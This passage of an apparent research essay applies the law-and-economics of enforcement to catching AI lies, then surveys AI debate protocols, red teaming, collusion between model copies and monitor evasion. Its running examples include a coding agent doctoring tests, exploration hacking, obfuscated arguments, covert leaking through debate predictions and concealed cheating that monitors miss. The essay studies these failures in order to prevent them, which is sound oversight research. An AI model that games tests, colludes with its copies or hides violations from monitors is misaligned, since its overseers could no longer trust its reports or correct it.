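Private enforcers will catch 15% of lies. The expected fine is then 150, which deters the 75 companies that would save less than that by lying. The other 25 lie anyway, and enforcers catch an average of 3.75 of them and collect 3,750 in fines. Catching 15% also costs 3,750, so any further searching would lose money. The amount of harm a lie does has no effect on this result, because the enforcers collect the fine but don't bear the harm.

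| Harm per lie | Best detection rate for a public enforcer | Companies that still lie | Private detection rate | Companies that still lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 75 | 15% | 25 |
| 200 | 15% | 25 | 15% | 25 |
| 300 | 20% | 0 | 15% | 25 |

When a lie causes harm of 100, the private enforcers do so much unnecessary searching that society would be better off with no enforcement. At a harm of 300, the public enforcer spends 5,000, deters everyone and collects nothing, which no private enforcer could afford to do.

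The shortfall can be measured by society's loss, which is the harm plus the search costs, minus what companies save. At a harm of 300, society loses 20,000 with no enforcement, 6,875 with private enforcers and 5,000 with the public one, so private enforcers provide most of the benefit. At a harm of 1,000, the loss with private enforcers rises to 24,375, while the loss with the public one stays at 5,000. Polinsky proved that if every potential offender can be deterred, public enforcement is better once the harm is large enough, no matter how much more it costs than private enforcement.

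Polinsky reaches a different conclusion from Landes and Posner because they assume that the ideal number of offences is never zero and that search costs shrink along with the number of offences. Polinsky allows for cases in which society should deter everyone, and argues that doing so would carry standing costs even if nobody broke the rule, such as paying police officers to stand on street corners. AI oversight has standing costs too, since someone has to store logs and run monitors even while the agents behave. For the most harmful AI lies, under-enforcement therefore looks like the bigger danger, which supports giving those lies to an overseer whose budget does not come from fines. For smaller harms, the choice depends on each enforcer's costs. In a version of the model where a single private firm was the cheapest enforcer and a public agency the most expensive, Polinsky found the private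 firm best for low harms, competing enforcers best for middling ones and the agency best for high ones.

Much of the trouble arises because companies can pay only so much, and penalising the dangerous act instead of the damage can ease it. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard storage tank with a 10% chance of bursting and doing $10 million of harm. A fine of $10 million after a burst and a fine of $1 million for using the tank deter equally well, but a small firm may be able to pay only the smaller one. In the same way, a scheme could reward an opponent for proving, before anybody pays a wrong bill, that an agent doctored its tests. The opponent would still catch the lie after the agent told it, but before most of the harm occurred.

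### Suits that pay and suits that help

Victims who sue have different incentives from bounty hunters, but theirs don't match society's either. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, argues that people deciding whether to sue ignore the legal costs they impose on others, which leads to too many suits. They also ignore the benefit to everyone else when potential wrongdoers become more careful, which leads to too few.

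Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, illustrates each with an example about accidents, assuming that injurers pay for any harm they cause, even if they were not careless. Suing costs a victim $3,000, and defending costs an injurer $2,000. In one example, an accident does $10,000 of harm, has a 10% chance of happening, and cannot be prevented. Victims always sue, since they spend $3,000 to gain $10,000. Society therefore spends an average of $500 on lawyers for each potential accident, without any gain in safety.

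In the other example, the harm is only $1,000, but a $10 precaution would reduce the chance of an accident from 10% to 1%. No victim will spend $3,000 to recover $1,000, so injurers take no precaution and the expected loss is $100. If victims did sue, injurers would spend the $10, and the total expected cost, including all the legal fees, would be $70.

The general conditions are easy to compare. Let *h* be the harm, *q* the chance of harm without suits, *q′* the chance with them, and *x* the cost of the precautions that suits bring about. A victim sues if the cost of suing is less than *h*. Suits are worthwhile for society if

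*q′* × (everyone's legal costs) < (*q* − *q′*) × *h* − *x*.

The right-hand side is the value of the harm prevented minus the cost of preventing it. A victim deciding whether to sue has no reason to calculate this difference.

Both examples have counterparts in AI. AI systems will sometimes make false statements that no developer could reasonably have prevented, and suits over these are mostly wasteful. The doctored test file is more like the $10 precaution, because the developer could cheaply have the agent's software refuse any change to that file. Shavell thinks excessive suits are less of a problem when victims have to prove negligence. That favours Evans and colleagues' proposed standard of negligent falsehood over a rule that makes companies pay for every false statement.

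Shavell also doubts that suits over faulty products add much safety, since firms that hurt their customers tend to lose them anyway. This assumes that customers find out. A customer who never learns that an agent lied will keep paying for it, so suits probably add more deterrence against concealed lies than against products that break visibly. But customers are also least able to sue over concealed lies, because they don't know about them.

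A class action makes small, scattered losses worth suing over, but Landes and Posner describe it as handing the victims' rights to the lawyer, who then has an incentive to sell the claims cheaply. If a court would give the customers' lawyer $500,000 of the $2 million lost to the 50,000 billing errors, the company might offer to settle for $1 million, including a $700,000 fee for the lawyer. The company would save $1 million, the lawyer would gain $200,000, and each customer would get $6 instead of $30.

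Becker and Stigler would let the lawyer keep the whole $2 million. The lawyer would then have no reason to accept less than the claim is worth, and the company would face the full penalty, but the customers would get nothing. Besides fairness, Landes and Posner give another reason to compensate victims, which is that people who expect no compensation start protecting themselves, sometimes at great cost. Users of AI might recheck everything an agent tells them, which would make the agent much less useful.

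### Settlements, staged offences and false accusations

As in the class action example, the finder and the offender can both gain from a deal whenever the finder would get less than the offender would pay. Landes and Posner see little difference between an ordinary out-of-court settlement and a bribe, except that the settlement is legal. Polinsky and Shavell add that settlements weaken deterrence, because offenders settle only when they do better that way than at trial. Higher penalties can make up for this.

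Paying off someone who finds a lie is less attractive if anyone else can still bring a claim. This protection fails when the first finder has the only evidence, such as a user with the only copy of a transcript. A confidential settlement also keeps the evidence from other customers, who may be using the same model and getting the same lies.

Offenders may also try to collect the reward themselves. In an example from Landes and Posner, someone steals $10 at a time, faces a fine of $1,000 and has a 1% chance of being caught. If the thief can always turn himself in just before an enforcer reaches him, he pays the $1,000 and gets it back as the reward. His only penalty is returning the $10, once in every hundred thefts on average. Excluding offenders from the reward would help, but a thief could hire someone to report him, and a developer could do the same through a friendly research firm. OpenAI's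 confession training deliberately lets a model keep its reward after confessing. That makes sense when the aim is to learn what the model did, but it would defeat a scheme meant to penalize companies.

The most obvious danger of paying for convictions is that it gives enforcers a reason to invent an offence, accuse the wrong person, tempt someone into an offence, or wait for a planned offence to happen because the reward is then larger. Landes and Posner think these abuses would occur but are not clearly worse under private enforcement. True claims are generally cheaper to prove than false ones, so framing the innocent is usually unprofitable. They also note that public enforcers commit the same abuses, which led courts to develop rules against entrapment.

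For AI, this is too optimistic about entrapment. An opponent can easily send a model thousands of prompts until it says something false, then submit that one answer. A reward scheme would have to pay only for lies told to real users, or require the finder to disclose every attempt. Someone who discovers the doctored tests in March may also prefer to wait until December to report them, when the software has sent out many more wrong bills. The risk that someone else will report them first discourages waiting, but only if other people can find the same evidence.

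The argument about framing depends on how easily a court can recognise the truth. A company can disprove an accusation about an edited file by producing the log, but will find it much harder to disprove one about what its model believed. It is therefore safer to base rewards on acts and false statements than on proof of an intention to deceive.

Wrongful findings are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence, because a company that may have to pay anyway has less reason to be honest. Suppose a court wrongly clears a fraction *a* of the guilty companies that come before it and wrongly condemns a fraction *b* of the innocent ones. Honesty then saves a company (1 − *a* − *b*) × *p* × *f* on average, where *p* is the chance of coming before the court and *f* is the fine. With a 10% chance, a fine of 1,000, and error rates of 20% and 10%, the saving is 70, compared with 100 if the court made no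 errors. Polinsky and Shavell add that wrongful findings drive people out of useful activities, so some companies might withdraw honest AI products.

### Changing the reward

Polinsky would correct over- and under-enforcement by separating the finder's bounty from the offender's fine. In the example with 100 companies, the fine stays at 1,000. When a lie causes 100 in harm, a bounty of about 333 per catch gets competing enforcers to stop at the ideal detection rate of 5%. When a lie causes 300 in harm, a bounty of 5,000 gets them to 19%, just short of complete deterrence. If the bounty exceeds the fine, taxpayers or a levy on AI companies must cover the difference.

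This works only if enforcers compete. In the same example, no bounty can get a monopolist to raise detection above 10%, because beyond that point more searching leaves fewer liars to catch. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* extends this argument about enforcers who are paid for each detection and expect strong deterrence to reduce their income. A government that wants private searchers to look for serious AI lies should therefore license more than one.

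Setting the bounty separately from the fine also brings back the incentives that Becker and Stigler wanted to remove. If the bounty is 333 and the fine is 1,000, the company and the person who found the lie both gain from any secret payment in between. If the bounty is 5,000, a company could stage a lie for a friend to report, pay the 1,000 fine and share the remaining 4,000. Polinsky accepts both risks but thinks a separate bounty may still be an improvement. Large bounties for AI lies would need particularly good evidence that the lie was real. The record of whistleblower lawsuits offers evidence of what bounties have achieved in practice.

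Another fix is to give one finder an exclusive right to the claim. If everyone can compete for every reward, several people may pay to search the same logs, and a finder who spends months investigating may lose the reward to someone who hears about the work and files first. But giving the right to whoever files first would be worse. Landes and Posner predict that people would file vague complaints against every large corporation and wait for real investigators to buy them out. They suggest that patent law, which deals with a similar problem, might help sort out competing claims. For AI, this could mean giving the right to the first person who submits a transcript and a way to reproduce the lie, though a company would then have to pay off only one person.

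Making losers pay the winner's costs discourages baseless claims. Suppose the reward is 1,000, the finder spends 100 on the case, and the company spends 500 on its defence. If each side pays its own costs, a claim is worth bringing when its chance of success exceeds 10%. If the loser pays both sides' costs, the chance has to exceed 37.5%. This deters many weak accusations, but it also deters true ones that are hard to prove, as those against an AI company may well be while the company has the logs. Requiring companies to keep logs, and letting a court order their release, would make true claims more likely to succeed without helping false ones.

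Bounty hunters are unlikely to build that kind of record themselves. Polinsky and Shavell observe that private enforcers invest too little in shared systems such as fingerprint databases because they can't capture all the benefits. An archive of AI transcripts that outsiders could search under supervision would have the same problem, so governments or developers would have to pay for it before later opponents could make much use of it.

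## The case for putting an opponent inside the oversight process

An opponent inside the oversight process can have both a motive to find an AI system's lies and access to the logs. A customer's lawyer has the motive but rarely sees the logs, and may arrive after the wrong bills have gone out. The developer's overseer can read the logs but may gain nothing from finding a lie. In this approach, the overseer becomes a judge, and an opponent, usually another AI model, earns a reward for showing that an answer is wrong before anyone accepts it. In the billing example, the opponent would see the original test file and the coding agent's command log.

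Courts in Britain and America rely largely on opposing parties to challenge each other's claims, and economists have studied when it makes sense to hear two biased parties instead of one neutral one.

### Why two biased advocates can inform a judge

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when someone can make the right decision using only information from people who care about the outcome. In their model, the parties can withhold facts but cannot forge them. With only one party, the decision-maker has to be shrewd enough to work out what that party would want to hide and to treat silence as an admission. With several, she can be naive, provided that whenever she is about to decide wrongly, at least one of them would prefer the right decision. That party then has a reason to reveal the missing facts.

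Suppose the developer is about to accept code that passed doctored tests. The rival's goal is to get her to reject it, so it shows her the original file. If she is instead about to reject honest code because the rival hinted at tampering, the agent shows her the log. She doesn't need to understand either one's motives to use this evidence.

This argument fails if both parties want to hide the same fact, if neither knows it, or if the judge cannot follow the proof. It also assumes that neither party can forge evidence. That is reasonable for a log that neither model can edit, but not for a long argument about why the code is correct, since a model can put anything into an argument.

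In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) study how to get people to look for evidence, assuming that pay can depend only on the final decision. This makes it hard to reward a neutral investigator for looking for reasons on both sides, because if she finds some on each side, they cancel out and the decision is the same as if she had found nothing.

In an example based on their model, each search costs 10 and has a 30% chance of turning up evidence. A neutral investigator plans both searches in advance and earns a bonus if the decision moves away from the default in either direction. One search gives her a 30% chance of the bonus, and doing both raises it only to 42%. The second search is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least 83, so she collects 35 on average for work that costs 20. Two advocates, each paid only when the decision goes their way, each win 21% of the time. A bonus of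 48 covers each advocate's costs, and their combined pay averages 20. If searches succeed half the time or more, no bonus will persuade the neutral investigator to do both.

Advocates lose their advantage if the developer can reward models directly for finding evidence. Developers can often do this with AI, since a program can reward a model for each altered test it finds. Advocates are more useful when it is hard to value a piece of evidence apart from the decision it supports, such as whether a design is safe.

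*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates with one who only listens to the two sides. The listener can do better even when the investigator is as well informed as the parties are on average, because the listener can choose who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a coding agent makes a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the agent can prove it 90% of the time. If it is false, a rival can prove that 50% of the time. An investigator who learns the truth 70% of the time and otherwise guesses will be wrong in 15% of cases. A listener who rules against the agent whenever neither side proves anything will be wrong only when the agent cannot prove a true claim, which is 5% of cases. If both sides could prove their case 70% of the time, the listener would learn nothing from their silence and would do no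 better than the investigator. The agent that did the work usually has the better evidence, so this result suggests putting the burden of proof on that agent.

### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game that would extend this idea from evidence to arguments. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater wins, the other loses. Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose what to defend, and both may give the same answer. One model can learn the game by playing against itself many times, as Go programs do. After training, the developer can use the model's answer without holding a debate.

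The case for an opponent depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues state but do not prove in general. If the claim holds, the best way to win the debate is to tell the truth.

A debate can be much shorter than the full argument for an answer because it follows only the disputed part. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrate this in *Writeup* with a debater who claims there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The debater has to break the claim down, and says five of the primes are no bigger than 10. The opponent knows there are only four and challenges that part. The debater then says two of the five are from 6 to 10, and the opponent challenges that too. The judge only has to check those five numbers, where she finds one prime, 7. If the original claim had been about the first million numbers, about 20 halvings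 would have left her a single number to check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example with code in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI submits a large change to a program, and a second AI, the critic, claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic picks out a step that calls a software library and says that the library doesn't behave that way. The first AI cites the documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can then settle the matter by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

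A good opponent will attack the weakest point in an answer, so the judge can assess the whole answer from that one line of argument. She must therefore rule against a debater who loses that point, however convincing their other points sounded. People find this unnatural, and it works badly for questions where the conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, because no single piece decides the answer. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack overconfidence.

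### What perfect debaters could prove

To show how much a judge could gain from debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program *H* that answers yes or no. *H* runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They then ask what kinds of question *q* the program could settle with different kinds of help.

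| Help the judge receives | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) = yes | P |
| One AI offers a proof *x* | some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) = yes | NP |
| A second AI replies with *y* | some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = yes for every *y* | Σ₂P |
| The two AIs keep taking turns | the first AI can always force a yes | PSPACE |

NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. Making a school timetable may take weeks, for example, but anybody can check that no teacher has two classes at once. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time. It includes NP, and computer scientists think it is much larger. One PSPACE problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Nobody could list every possible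 reply in a proof, but two perfect players could settle the question by playing the game once while a judge checked that they followed the rules and counted the score.

The theorem assumes debaters who play perfectly with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs on the last step. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, and they list several ways that real debates could fail. People may refuse to give up a false belief. They may not understand an argument that uses unfamiliar concepts, even if each step is simple. Training a powerful AI to be as convincing as possible also sounds like training it to deceive. They reply that ordinary training can already teach a model to fool whoever scores it, while debate at least rewards a second model for pointing this out. Experiments on whether debate helps real judges have had mixed results.

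### Vague claims and flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and colleagues tried debate in 2019 with people playing the AIs, using physics puzzles that confuse most judges. In a puzzle about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The debater could defend each step by changing what "the iceberg" meant. It meant the ice and the air together if the opponent questioned the spilling, but only the ice if the opponent questioned the sinking.

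The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. If it commits to one meaning, the opponent attacks the part that this meaning makes false. If different copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. People can only imitate this procedure, but AI models are easy to copy. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate from PSPACE to the larger complexity class NEXP.

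In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano then described a problem that cross-examination does not solve. A dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal flaw that neither side can find.

Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding the factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater says that the number has no factors, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. The opponent knows that one of these two claims is false but cannot tell which without finding a factor. If it guesses wrong, the judge sees a true claim and rules for the liar.

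The debaters in the physics experiments found a general method for making such arguments. They chose a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. They argued that the claim was true, then added another like it that built on the first, and so on. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such claims are all true is less than 1 in 1,000, and the debater can use the false ones to support almost anything. The opponent can see that the argument has gone wrong but can't tell which step is at fault.

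The judge cannot distrust every long argument, because an honest one may also have hundreds of steps that all need to be right. Checking a few steps rarely exposes a dishonest argument, because almost all of its steps are correct too. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking ten at random will find it 1% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

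A rival that suspects a flaw somewhere in a coding agent's 50,000 lines of code may be right and still lose the debate.

### Writing out every step

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the debater show all its work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a design in which a debater, Alice, writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Her opponent, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any error by going through the steps himself, so Alice cannot hide one. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

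Brown-Cohen and colleagues would also keep using Bob after training. No person would judge these debates, but the system would trust Alice's answer only if Bob raised no objection. For the billing code, an opponent could challenge the agent's report before the code affected customers.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later calculated, in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), how little the judge has to read if the debaters have unlimited computing power. For a calculation with *s* logical operations, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough. With about a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the operation Bob disputes and three to check its two inputs and its output.

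Human judges disagree, so the 2023 design has Alice predict how people would judge each step. For example, she might review research on caffeine and learning, and leave out a study because she expects 75% of people to see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The size of this group does not depend on the length of the argument. However, by the formula in the proof, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million judgements, even when small errors in the steps change the conclusion by no more than their own size. A practical version would have to use far fewer judgements and accept a weaker guarantee.

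A more basic limitation is that Alice must be able to write out an argument that people could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impractical. A model may have learned shortcuts that work but that people cannot judge. If it solves a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, and each takes 1,000 simpler steps to justify to a person, the full argument has a million steps. Having Alice write out only her own 1,000 steps and justify the one Bob chooses would take 2,000 steps in all, but this can bring back the obfuscation problem, because Bob may know that one of her steps is wrong without knowing which.

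### Making unfindable flaws count against the argument

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes who loses when nobody can find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, as before. Bob gives a probability that each one is true, instead of picking one to attack. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she is right, she earns points based on the size of his error. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's estimates.

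Suppose Alice makes ten smaller claims and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about one percentage point. Alice can show only that Bob is unsure, so she earns very little. If she is honest and knows that all ten claims are true, she can keep choosing claims that Bob doubts until the judge confirms one of them. The points available increase with each round, so this final win outweighs her earlier losses.

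Bob only needs to find probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth, not the flaw itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can do this with a limited amount of extra computation. The limit grows roughly eightfold with each additional claim that Alice makes in a round, so she can make only a few at a time.

The design also requires Alice's argument to be stable. Suppose each of the smaller claims has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the chance that the conclusion changes is at most *ρ* × *ε*. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, the conclusion that most studies support it is stable with *ρ* = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. An argument is much less stable if a small doubt about each step makes the conclusion very doubtful.

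If Alice cannot find a stable argument, she will tend to lose even when she is right. This keeps false claims out but makes the design less useful. For code, she must supply enough tests for her claim to survive doubts about any one of them, which would be a sensible demand anyway. She must also answer every smaller claim herself, which a model that relies on intuition may not be able to do.

Another practical difficulty is that the guaranteed average score for an honest Alice is very small. It is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of rounds in which she breaks a claim down. With *ρ* = 4 and five such rounds, that is 1/4,096, while she can gain or lose up to a whole point in a single debate. She may do better than the guarantee, but a signal that small would be hard to learn from. The result is also recent, and three of the co-authors found and corrected an error in an earlier version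 of the main theorem.

### Whether the judge needs an opponent at all

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two equally capable models, rewards that make them argue properly, and honesty from at least one of the models. They looked for ways to check a single model instead.

Cryptographers know how a weak computer can verify the work of a powerful one it doesn't trust. Their methods work for tasks with an exact mathematical definition but fail when some steps depend on human judgement. No method that uses only one model can work for every such task, because if the conclusion depends on every human judgement being right, the judge has to check them all.

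But Chen and colleagues prove that one model is enough when the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same even if a small share of the judgements are wrong. This is similar to the stability that prover-estimator debate requires of an honest argument. The judge can then check a random sample of the judgements, on the order of 100 if the conclusion survives errors in 1% of them. This result weakens the case for an opponent on questions where the evidence is plentiful and no single piece matters much. An opponent adds most when one step can be decisive, like the edit to the test file, and the opponent can find that step.

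### From winning debates to a safe system

To rely on debate, a company would need reason to think that a model trained this way is honest enough for its job. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what that reasoning would have to include. A safety case is the argument and evidence that a system is safe for a given purpose. In this one, an AI company uses a model somewhat more capable than people to do AI research, and the danger is that the model sabotages the work, for example by inventing results. One copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and returns a report, and the company then resets the data centre.

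The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training while the model is in use keeps that share below a set limit.
4. The setting can tolerate that many wrong answers.

Claim 2 depends on good human judgement and on a form of debate that defeats obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind.

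Claim 1 is in doubt because of a problem called exploration hacking. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that a model tries. A model might always withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from hearing it. Training would then never reward it for using that argument, and the debates would still look like good play. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob harder against her. If her score hardly drops, she was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

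Claim 4 limits the argument to cases where the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training, is small compared with what is at stake. If a wrong bill costs at most $40 and the company retrains its agent after every 5,000 bills, the total harm is at most $200,000, which the company may be able to refund. This calculation does not work for a model that can do lasting damage by deceiving its overseers once. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from this sketch. It is most useful as a list of what would have to be true for such an argument to hold.

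### How a red team differs

Debate tests one answer to one question, while a red team searches many situations for any in which the system fails. The red team can choose the conditions and does not need to defend a rival answer. To test the coding agent, it might write tests that no honest program could pass, vary how closely someone seems to be watching, and run the agent thousands of times. If the agent doctors its tests in one job out of 1,000, a red team that runs 3,000 realistic trials has about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. A debate about a single job would most likely find nothing because the agent doctors its tests so rarely.

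The judge's task is also easier, because a successful red team can hand over the prompt, the log and the altered file, and anyone can rerun the case. Since this evidence has a clear value on its own, the developer can pay for each failure found and does not need the opposing advocates that Dewatripont and Tirole describe.

A red team that finds nothing proves little, because it may have missed the right conditions or the agent may have recognised the test and behaved well. Red teaming also doesn't protect the customer whose software the agent is writing today, unless the developer fixes what the red team found. Some failures are also hard to recognise. If the red team considers the agent's recommended design unsafe but the agent defends it, the judge may want a debate over that one answer. The methods therefore complement each other, because red teams find suspicious cases and debate helps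 settle those that nobody can check directly.

### Copies that might cover for each other

The easiest way to get evenly matched debaters is to use the same model on both sides. Irving and colleagues favour this because a much stronger debater could tell lies that a weaker one couldn't refute. But two copies of the same model might collude.

The zero-sum reward is the main protection against collusion. Two copies cannot both gain from a lie, because the one that exposes it wins what the other loses. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both copies when both seem honest, since they could then agree on the same false story. They also suggest giving each copy access to the other's activations. Each could then easily notice when the other lies deliberately, though the lie might still be hard to prove to the judge.

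All this assumes that the copies are trying to win the debate. If training has given the model another aim, such as hiding a weakness in the company's monitoring, both copies share that aim and may avoid the subject. They would not need to communicate, since each could predict what the other would do. Such a failure could resemble that of FAR.AI's deliberately flawed monitor, which approved dangerous help whenever it came from a copy of itself.

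Copies can also fail together without colluding. If the model misunderstands a library function, the agent will misuse it and the critic will miss the error. In Milgrom and Roberts's terms, neither party has the missing information. Critics from other companies would have different blind spots, but they might be much weaker or stronger than the agent. A developer could test for both problems by planting known lies in one side's answers and counting how many the other side exposes.

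*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a more precise account of when different models can correct each other. Suppose two coding models value correct code equally, but one favors writing as much code as possible and the other as little as possible. Neither model's preferences exactly match the developer's, but the average of the two does. The paper proves that if a user's interests are close to some weighted average of the models' interests, competition between the models can serve her about as well as a model that shared her interests exactly. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no model could gain by changing its strategy alone. The condition is easier to meet when the models are more varied. It fails when they all share a bias, such as a preference for long code, because no weighted average removes it. If the opponents are two copies with the same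 bias, only the zero-sum reward sets them against each other.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask how far a designer can get by choosing the rewards. In their main examples, the right action is *θ*, and a person loses (*a* − *θ*)² if an AI does *a* instead. The AI has a bias *b*, so it would rather do *θ* + *b*, and the designer does not know *b*. They prove three results about systems with more than one AI:

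- If AIs with different characters also hold different beliefs about each other, the designer can bring about any outcome. She rewards each AI for accurate predictions about the others, which makes it reveal its own character, and then sets rewards that cancel its bias.
- If she knows roughly how the AIs' biases relate to one another, she can make each one's reward depend on what another does, and get close to the best possible outcome.
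- A weak monitor that can see a stronger AI's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, can control it even if the monitor is biased too. The designer limits the reward schemes that the monitor may choose from, so that its own interest leads it to the right one.

These results rely on rewards that are free and, in the case of the predictions, unlimited. The law is different, since a court cannot collect more than a company owns, while a developer can multiply a training reward by 1,000 at will. The results also assume that AIs respond to rewards as the theory predicts, and the last one assumes that the monitor sees the stronger AI's bias correctly. Bergemann and colleagues describe their examples as deliberately simple, and the results are not evidence that current models would behave this way.

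### A correct verdict from a judge who has been steered

Even a debate that ends with the right verdict can leave the judge with other beliefs that a debater wanted her to have. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is unsafe, and one debater could prove this in many ways, but chooses evidence that also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge rules correctly on safety but also comes to blame the maintenance crew.

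If the crew did neglect the bridge, the judge has learned something true that she did not ask about. If the crew did not, the debater has created a false belief without making a false statement, as Mary did with her answer about Valentino. The reward is the same in both cases because it depends only on the verdict about safety.

Holland and colleagues prove that the 2023 version of debate lets Alice leak a secret through her predictions of how people would judge each step. Bob can successfully object only to errors large enough to measure, so she can raise all her predictions slightly to hint that a hidden fact is true, or lower them to hint that it is false. With the same settings that led to 20 million judgements per dispute, shifts of just under 1/2,400 barely affect her chance of winning. The amount of information leaked grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, so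 over several million steps these shifts can reveal a substantial part of the secret.

The proposed fix lets Bob object to a pattern of errors as well as to a single one. He can ask the judge to average Alice's errors over the last *W* steps, which mostly cancels random mistakes but leaves a steady bias visible. With *W* = 10,000, a debater who shifts every prediction by 1/15,000 wins at most once in 150 debates, while an honest one with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time. But the judge has to check many more steps, and the fix catches only steady shifts in numerical predictions. A debater could still choose which true facts about the bridge to present. The judge could ask whether anyone neglected the maintenance, but she would first have to notice that the debate had given her an opinion about it.

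## Whether penalising detected lies produces honesty or concealment

When a monitor catches the billing agent rewriting its tests, the company can retrain the agent and withhold the reward from every job in which the monitor flags a doctored test. The agent can then keep its rewards by no longer doctoring tests, or by doctoring them in ways that the monitor misses. Both behaviours score better than getting caught, and training strengthens whichever scores higher. Concealment can spread without any plan to deceive, because attempts that happen to escape the monitor keep their reward, and training makes similar attempts more common.

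Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that penalising a model for detected violations can teach it to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as guidance about what people want. More training could then make the model less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. Whether this happens depends on how much reward the model gets for evading the monitor compared with following the rules.

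### When concealment pays

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, treats a penalty as a form of natural selection, like a pesticide that leaves resistant insects to breed. In his model, an agent earns a reward of 1 for a completed job, and all costs are fractions of that reward. Four quantities matter most:

- *d*ₒ, the chance that the monitor detects overt cheating
- *d*ₖ, the chance that it detects concealed cheating, which is lower
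- *k*, the cost to the agent of cheating at all
- *c*, the extra cost of concealing it

Cheating that the monitor detects loses its reward, so on average overt cheating yields 1 − *d*ₒ − *k* and concealed cheating yields 1 − *d*ₖ − *c* − *k*. If the job is impossible, an honest agent gives up and gets 0.

Subtracting one payoff from the other gives the first condition. Concealed cheating pays more than overt cheating when

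*d*ₒ − *d*ₖ > *c*,

that is, when the lower chance of detection is worth more than the cost of concealment. If so, the penalty ends cheating on impossible jobs only when concealed cheating also pays less than giving up, which is the second condition:

*d*ₖ > 1 − *c* − *k*.

Suppose the monitor detects 90% of overt cheating and 40% of concealed cheating, and *k* and *c* are both 0.05. Honest work on a job that the agent can do lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2.

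| Behaviour | No penalty | Reward withheld if detected | Reward withheld, plus a fine of 1 | No reward for any cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Giving up on an impossible job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest work on a possible job | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

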